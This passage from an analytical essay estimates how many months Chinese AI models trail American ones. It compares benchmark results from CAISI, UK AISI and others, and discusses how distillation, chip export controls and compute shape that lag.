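| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

The models' release dates put bounds on the lag in months, which CAISI did not calculate from these scores. On both hacking tests and on software repair, Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, so it was more than five months behind. On the mathematics test it beat GPT-5, released in August, so it was less than three months behind there.

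CAISI's results also show why scores from different testers are hard to compare. R1 fixed 25 per cent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified when CAISI ran it, but 49 per cent in DeepSeek's own test. The two testers' GPQA scores for R1 were within about a point of each other. A model's score on a long software task depends on the tools, instructions and number of tokens the tester gives it, which matter much less on multiple-choice questions like GPQA's.

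### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two?

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that did give a lag in months. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Scores are again in per cent, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
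| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
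| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of differing difficulty. Each model i has a capability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

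CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then rescales θ so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, which multiplies its odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 99.8 per cent of the time on one that V4 solves 97 per cent of the time.

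CAISI converted scores into months by plotting 35 models by release date and fitting one line to the American frontier and another to the Chinese. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the lines were also about eight months apart. Assuming GPT-5 would score about 800, the American frontier rose nearly 60 points a month over those eight months. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about half a month.

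The choice of tests made much more difference. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek had reported a different set of tests from CAISI's, but there is no sign that it misreported its scores, since CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA Diamond. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks and by 35 on the other three, which tested hacking, translating programs and abstract reasoning. The questions on program translation and abstract reasoning are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained V4 on them.

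Saturation explains much of the difference between two months and eight, even if DeepSeek didn't tune V4 to public tests. Any model somewhat below the frontier will look close on tests that the best models have nearly solved, and far behind on tests they haven't. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same profile as V4, scoring within seven points of it on every benchmark used to test both.

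CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not choose them to make V4 look bad. But the overall result still depends on how it weighted them. Hacking and abstract reasoning made up two-fifths of the total, and V4's result in each came from a single test. In mathematics, V4 was as good as Opus 4.6 or better. Race advocates worry about whether a rival could match the frontier at long, unfamiliar work, and eight months is the better estimate for judging that.

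### British tests of hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two leading open models it tested in 2026 were Chinese.

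The institute used two kinds of test. In one, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it came out.

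A longer lag on longer tasks is to be expected, because small differences in reliability multiply over many steps. UK AISI gives its network results less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. GLM-5.2 had matched the closed models of February 2026. But in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had recorded, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to repeat them.

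The figures for hacking are close to estimates for AI in general. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone. People comparing web pages on the ranking site Arena preferred K3's designs to those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two models that were then 37 and 7 days old. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking, and its price was 40 per cent lower.

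Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, long texts or advanced mathematics. Clark thought K3 was brittle in a way that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on tests at the expense of other abilities.

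Scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes that combine many tests. They counted the months since the release of the American models that scored just above and just below K3. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's capability index.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and does not adjust for each test's difficulty. Epoch AI's index estimates that difficulty, much as CAISI does. K3's score on Epoch AI's index was still preliminary. One of the results that lowered it was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right, and if so, the two results are compatible.

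*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, measured how far K3 and other models could get in exploiting 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, K3 32.2 and GLM-5.2 24.4, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models managed to run arbitrary code through 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 through none.

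On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI did not give K3's lag in months, and they based its overall hacking score on the V8 flaws alone. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so K3 was compared with versions available to those companies but not to customers.

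Two months after its release, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Testers usually measure a Chinese model's lag at release, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until a better Chinese model comes out. If that happens every three months, the average lag is about a month and a half longer than the lag on release day.

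### What a gap of 3 per cent means

In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model with 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4 Pro. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the smaller model scored higher than V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. V4.1 Flash also beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) found that early outside tests showed a very good price for the performance, not a clear lead.

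In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind the best American one, the smallest gap on record. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year and about 9 per cent in May. The underlying scores, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), come from LiveBench, a public ranking based on questions and puzzles. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and two other Chinese models were in the top 15.

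These percentages are a poor measure of the lag. With a maximum score of 100, V4.1 Flash got 18.9 per cent wrong and Anthropic's model 16.6, so DeepSeek's model made about 14 per cent more errors. That gap could amount to one month of progress or six, depending on how fast the top score was rising, and scores rise slowly near the maximum. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, warned that such rankings change.

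Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points on Arena, or 2.7 per cent. This widely quoted percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent and change nothing else. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 39-point lead means that people preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. In May 2023, when the lead was over 300 points, they would have preferred the leading American model's answer at least 85 per cent of the time.

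A month later, on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which CAISI called the best Chinese model it had tested. A 400-point lead on that scale also means ten times the odds, but of solving a task rather than of pleasing a reader. Most questions people type into Arena don't need a frontier model, so a somewhat weaker one answers them nearly as well. The gap that an ordinary user notices had almost closed by 2026, but Chinese models still trailed on difficult work.

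### The forecast of nine months

At the end of November 2026 the lag seemed about to grow again. A headline above *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The figure comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, about new American restrictions on chips and on distillation. According to a summary in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), The Information reported that DeepSeek researchers had discussed the gap internally in October. They estimated that it could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if Chinese laboratories completely lost the ability to distil American models.

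It is therefore a conditional guess by unnamed researchers. Although the headline mentions export controls, the guess predates the November rule on renting chips abroad, so it cannot include that rule's effect. By the researchers' reasoning, the lag would be longer if both restrictions work and shorter if laboratories find ways around the limits on distillation.

The more useful part may be the researchers' estimate that the present gap is three to six months. That is shorter than CAISI's figure for V4 in the spring, longer than the one or two months that some rankings suggested for K3, and close to what UK AISI measured. The researchers were talking among themselves, so they had less reason to make their company look good than the company did when it published its benchmarks.

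### Interested testers and unreleased models

Nearly everyone who measured the lag had a reason to prefer one answer. When NIST published CAISI's first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". On the Chinese side, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since.

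CAISI has a stake in an American lead, so its findings are worth checking against other sources, and some support them. UK AISI, which has less at stake, also found V4 Pro more than seven months behind on long attacks, though only five months behind on narrow tasks. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, roughly the areas where CAISI found V4 weakest.

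Both institutes' estimates start from the dates American companies released their models, which can be months after their staff began using them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected partners received it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar capability, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the staff. If American companies usually wait that long, the true lag is longer than the measured one, although Chinese companies also take time to test and release their models. Scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs much more thoroughly, which could account for about a month of the difference.

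A withheld model can also leave the measured lag unchanged while the leader pulls away. The usual method measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level. K3 matched American models from early 2026, and the models Anthropic withheld could not change that date. A planner may care more about how long China will take to match the best model that exists now. By extending the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months.

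None of these figures is close to the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. Adding three and a half months to CAISI's eight months gives about a year, half of what he wanted, and the lag stayed below two years for every Chinese release from Kimi K2 Thinking to V4.1 Flash. The lead claim has therefore failed for his plan. A plan that needs three months to test a new model could still work if the leaders were willing to use their lead for testing.

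### From months to compute

The calculation of how long a follower with less compute must wait also works in reverse, turning a lag into a gap in compute. If the frontier's effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows by a factor of G each year, a leader that is m months ahead has an advantage of

R = G^(m/12)

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods alone multiply effective compute by six a year, so G is 6 if the leaders' training runs have stopped growing. If the runs also grow fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute was growing in 2026, G is 24. With an eight-month lag, the leader has 6^(8/12) = 3.3 times as much effective compute as the follower in the first case and 24^(8/12) = 8.3 times as much in the second.

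| Estimate | Lag in months | Gap if G = 6 | Gap if G = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own tests | 2 | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| V4 Pro, CAISI | 8 | 3.3× | 8.3× |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI's narrow tasks | 4 | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI's long attack | 7 | 2.8× | 6.4× |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 5 | 2.1× | 3.8× |
| DeepSeek researchers' forecast | 9 | 3.8× | 10.8× |

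The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that effective compute grows steadily. Progress actually comes in jumps, so a follower can be only a few months behind but much less capable if the leader has just made one. The formula also doesn't show whether a gap comes from chips or methods. A 3.3-fold gap could mean that a Chinese laboratory has equally good methods but less than a third of the compute, or as much compute but worse methods.

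Estimates of actual compute are rough too, and they mostly describe companies' whole stocks of chips, not single training runs. In 2025 the AI Futures Project thought OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Used in reverse, the formula turns that ratio into a lag of 6 to 9 months if G is 24, which fits CAISI's result. If G is 6, the lag is 11 to 15 months, which is longer than anyone measured for V4. Amodei had guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. That implies a lag of 3 to 4 months if G is 24 and 5 to 7 months if G is 6, which also fits several of the measurements. The measured lags are therefore not enough to tell which estimate is right.

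By Parekh's figure, Nvidia's chips supplied more than 25 times as much AI compute in 2026 as Huawei's. If Chinese laboratories had had one twenty-fifth as much compute as the frontier laboratories and no other help, the formula would put them about 12 months behind at the faster rate and 22 at the slower. All the measured lags are shorter, so the Chinese laboratories must have had foreign chips, other makers' chips, help from American models or better methods than the formula assumes.

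### Did only a few companies keep up?

Many more companies make good reasoning models now, so Amodei's prediction that few would continue to make them was wrong if taken literally. The fairer test of it is how many companies stay within a few months of the best public model.

By that test, at least four Chinese companies were near the frontier in 2026. China Daily reported in October that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were close to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, some of them above DeepSeek's. ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 was the best Chinese model on Arena in March. With Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, that makes about ten companies in two countries. The lead among Chinese developers also changed often. Depending on the test, the best Chinese model came from Moonshot in November 2025, ByteDance in March 2026, DeepSeek in April, Z.ai in June, Moonshot again in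 July and DeepSeek in September. If any one of these companies had shut down, the best Chinese models would have been at most a few months further behind.

Some counts are much higher. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other industries that have started building their own models. But Gul counts companies strong enough to change the price of AI, and a company can do that with a good, cheap model that is well behind the frontier.

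The number of companies that count as keeping up also depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index or on narrow hacking tasks includes Moonshot and Z.ai, while a three-month cutoff on those measures leaves only American companies. Amodei thought few companies would keep up because they would lack the chips, and no Chinese company has disclosed having close to a million. Several still stayed within half a year of the frontier for nearly two years after he wrote.

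## What still limited Chinese laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time, Liang Wenfeng talked with them for almost four hours and said that compute was still the biggest problem in AI. He said his team knew which direction to take and how to train its models, and that only a lack of computing resources held it back. This account comes from *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), an article by the business news service Yicai on 央广网, the website of China's national radio.

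Liang had a reason to describe a shortage that money might relieve, but he had already blamed the chip embargo before R1, when High-Flyer paid for everything. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek likewise acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training had taken fewer total FLOP, and said it planned to scale up pretraining. R1 had also trailed o1 most on factual recall, the ability that depends most on the size of the training run, so clever training methods had helped least there.

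By the autumn, DeepSeek was no longer short of money. In October it reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, in a second funding round from nearly 30 institutions, including the internet company Tencent. At $30,000 a chip, that would pay for about 500,000 H100s, but no one could legally sell them to a Chinese company.

### Rationing free users

On 16 November many users of DeepSeek's free app found new limits on it. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some reached their daily quota in less than two hours, and the limit on pasted text fell to about 40,000 characters. The app also refused to continue long conversations left idle for a week, or in some cases three days. Its notices gave a lack of computing power as the reason. Developers who pay for access had separate limits.

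The shortage followed a surge in use. V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens between 9 and 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In a week in mid-September it had handled 15.8 trillion. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. If V4.1 Flash used 37 billion parameters per token, as V3 did, the November traffic would come to

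2 × 37 billion × 59.2 trillion = 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more computation in one week than V3's entire training took, and it would occupy about 18,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The real figure is probably lower, because servers can store and reuse their work on text they have already processed. Other companies also host the model, so DeepSeek did not have to supply all of this computation itself, but the total excludes DeepSeek's own app.

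The limits are only moderate evidence that export controls were working, because every company restricts what it gives away and DeepSeek has never tried hard to make money from its app. Some users complained that they were willing to pay and could not. However, the paid service was unreliable too. 央广网 counts at least five partial outages or faults across the chat service and the paid interface between the start of October and mid-November, and on 15 October the service was down for five hours. A developer in this position can still train a model close to the frontier, but it has to choose between training another and meeting demand for the one it has.

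### How many chips China had

Estimates of national shares are rough. The forecasts that race advocates relied on in 2025 put the United States at 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China at 15 per cent, while a later forecast put China at about 5 per cent, measured in H100 equivalents. Buyers had acquired the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If China held 5 per cent of that total, it had the equivalent of 1 million H100s, enough for 34 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

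China therefore had enough chips for a single frontier run of that size, but they were spread over many owners and most were needed for other work. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. The gap would be smaller for Alibaba and ByteDance, which run large clouds of their own.

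Domestic chips could in principle make up the difference, but in 2026 Huawei was on course to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, or fewer than 40,000 H100 equivalents for every million from Nvidia. At the usual 40 per cent of peak speed, 40,000 H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. Nvidia was making many millions, so Huawei's output was large enough for several frontier-size training runs, but far too small to give Chinese companies as many chips as their American competitors for everything else.

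Even with enough Huawei chips, a laboratory might not be able to train a frontier model on them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend chips to run the model. Training is harder on hardware than running a model because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and one failure can stop them all. A frontier model that a Chinese company pretrained entirely on Chinese chips would be the clearest evidence against the location claim.

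### From selling chips to renting them

American policy on weaker chips changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China by requiring licences. In July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, in return for 25 per cent. In January a rule in the Federal Register (2026) let officials decide case by case on licences for chips like the H200, which they had previously presumed they would refuse.

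The January rule classified chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 qualified for the softer treatment if they also met a limit on memory speed and the seller met certain conditions.

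Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not buy the chips. A company in Hangzhou could, for example, train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre.

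On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule to narrow this route. In its announcement, BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and called the hardware "super intelligence" chips. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

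"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of V3, DeepSeek's 2024 model, in about 150 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take them more than a year, and one of 10^26 FLOP more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips to fine-tune models, run modest experiments or slowly repeat V3's training, but not enough to train a frontier model.

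Morrison Foerster describe several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- Operators have to add up the compute in linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network.
- A data centre that starts with permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence at that point.
- The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component does not apply.
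- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deals contestable, so the old rental route may have been less secure than the 2009 opinion implied.

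The rule may still leave one gap. Forty separate data centres with 750 H100s each would hold 30,000, about as many as a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Linking them for a single run would bring them under the rule, but laboratories can run small experiments, produce training examples and answer customers' queries at sites that never exchange data. If BIS keeps the current definition after the public comment period ends in January, the rule will do more to prevent large pretraining runs than to limit a laboratory's other work.

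The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its export control on AI model weights. The government had stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025. The United States removed the control on weights and tightened its export controls on chips a month after China proposed licensing the export of its large models.

None of this can explain how well Chinese models did before the winter of 2026. Their developers could rent computing power in foreign data centres under the old rules, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how much they rented. If that access kept Chinese models close to Western ones, those trained during 2027 should fall further behind.

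### Learning from someone else's model

A laboratory can also benefit from another developer's compute by distilling that developer's models, which means training on their outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. DeepSeek said V3's training data contained text from OpenAI's models only because that text was on web pages DeepSeek had collected. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

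The accusation against MiniMax involved at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 10,000. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion to train its small models to reason like R1. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1 million, far less than it costs to work out how to produce them.

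Even if the count is right, it does not show how much MiniMax's models gained. Evidence from other models suggests that the gain can be large but uneven. These are R1's scores beside those of four models that DeepSeek distilled from it, using base models from Alibaba:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
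| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on ordinary mathematics problems but less than half of its score on graduate-level science. A developer can use distillation to reproduce one narrow skill with a tiny fraction of the original compute, but needs a much larger model to rival the original in general ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but says the evidence is patchy.

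It describes distillation as one of three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The other two are to invent better methods faster than the leaders do, and to copy the leaders' methods. Each narrows the gap only if the follower gains more than the leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the advantage in inventing new methods. A small budget encourages bold ideas that save compute, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and its GRPO training method, and a laboratory with enormous training runs has more to lose if a gamble fails. But the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI or Google, which had far more compute. The leaders can also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000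 at DeepSeek.

Copying methods works surprisingly well, but the leader moves on while the follower finds out which details matter and then spends perhaps three months on a training run. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built one that scored 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90, with little public information about how AlphaFold worked. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. Much of what helps a follower is knowing that something is possible. Leaders can copy too, and more easily when a follower publishes its papers and weights.

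Epoch AI therefore expects distillation to help a follower most, and doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold gap. If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by 3 to 5, a tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of between 2 and 3.3. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the follower would be five to eight months behind, which fits the measured lags.

DeepSeek's researchers implied a similar figure when they estimated that losing access to American models could lengthen the lag from between three and six months to nine. The additional three to six months correspond to a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 if effective compute grows sixfold a year, or 2.2 to 4.9 if it grows 24-fold. Both calculations start from guesses, one by outsiders and one by insiders, so neither is strong evidence on its own. Together they suggest that distillation matters a good deal, but that Chinese laboratories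 would still be competing without it.

If followers rely on distillation, their cheap training runs are weaker evidence of how much compute a new capability needs, because the teacher model's developer paid for some of what the student model learns. Distillation also cannot start until the teacher exists and its owner lets outsiders use it. OpenAI and Anthropic can block suspicious accounts, reserve a model for chosen customers or keep it to themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic was already keeping its best model internal, so competitors could not distil it. That model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. The 6.9-point gap was larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

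This dependence has limits. Models learn to act over many steps mainly through their own trial and error, so a follower has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Once it can do that, its models may learn things the teacher model did not. Western laboratories can also draw on Chinese models. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on text from DeepSeek's, though it puts little weight on this kind of evidence.

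### Kaplan's account of compute

If, as Kaplan disclosed in December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, then Chinese laboratories were close behind a company whose typical training run was well within China's means. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that algorithmic progress had been so fast that it accounted for most of the growth in capability, and that total training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. Kaplan thought that as AI made research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow itself down.

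That sentence would have surprised most planners in 2023 and 2024. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. Renting the compute for a run just below 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the disclosure. First, the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to be exceptions. In the LessWrong thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute, and he guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Second, he speculated that one of the Opus models trained with less compute had learned from a larger Anthropic model during pretraining. If so, Anthropic was distilling its own work,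 and the smaller training run depended on a larger one, as a Chinese laboratory's might.

The next run may also be much bigger. Anthropic had postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and Nesov guessed that this run would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would need about 434,000 H100s for 100 days, or more than 40% of China's million. If bigger runs still bring new capabilities, access to chips may again determine who can attempt one. These are an outsider's guesses, but nothing Anthropic has published contradicts them.

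Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Liang had told his investors much the same five months earlier. Kaplan led research at a company with some of the largest clusters in the world and Liang had too few chips to serve his users, but both thought that more compute would let them make better models. Both also had reasons to say so, since both companies were raising money and Anthropic supports tight chip controls. But a laboratory's spending is harder to dismiss than its statements, and Epoch AI finds that most of the compute laboratories pay for goes to experiments.

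### Compute for research

An experiment can take a surprising share of a laboratory's chips because some methods show their value only at large scale. A laboratory that can afford only small tests might discard such methods. Suppose researchers want to test 100 ideas, each with and without the change, in runs of 10^23 FLOP. The total is

100 × 2 × 10^23 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is five times the compute of V3's whole training. Most of the ideas will fail, and no technical report will list them. Anyone who then copies the few that worked avoids the cost of the failures.

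Copying does not remove the need for experiments, however. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders' publications and models. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, at close to the scale they are then using. If so, the dependence on scale inflates their estimates of progress only slightly.

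AI systems that do research would give companies another use for compute. A company with a model that can write code, run tests and interpret the results can use more chips to run more copies of it and the experiments they propose, even if it doesn't sell the model to anyone. In November the evaluator METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Earlier in the week of Cotra's post, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

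Faster research at the top could separate the leaders from their followers without much change in the lag. Suppose a follower has effective compute 3.3 times smaller than the leader's, and both improve sixfold a year. The follower is eight months behind. Now let AI double the leader's pace, so that its effective compute grows 36-fold in a year, while the follower's still grows sixfold. After that year the gap has widened from 3.3-fold to 20-fold. But the lag is

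12 × log 20 / log 36 = 10 months

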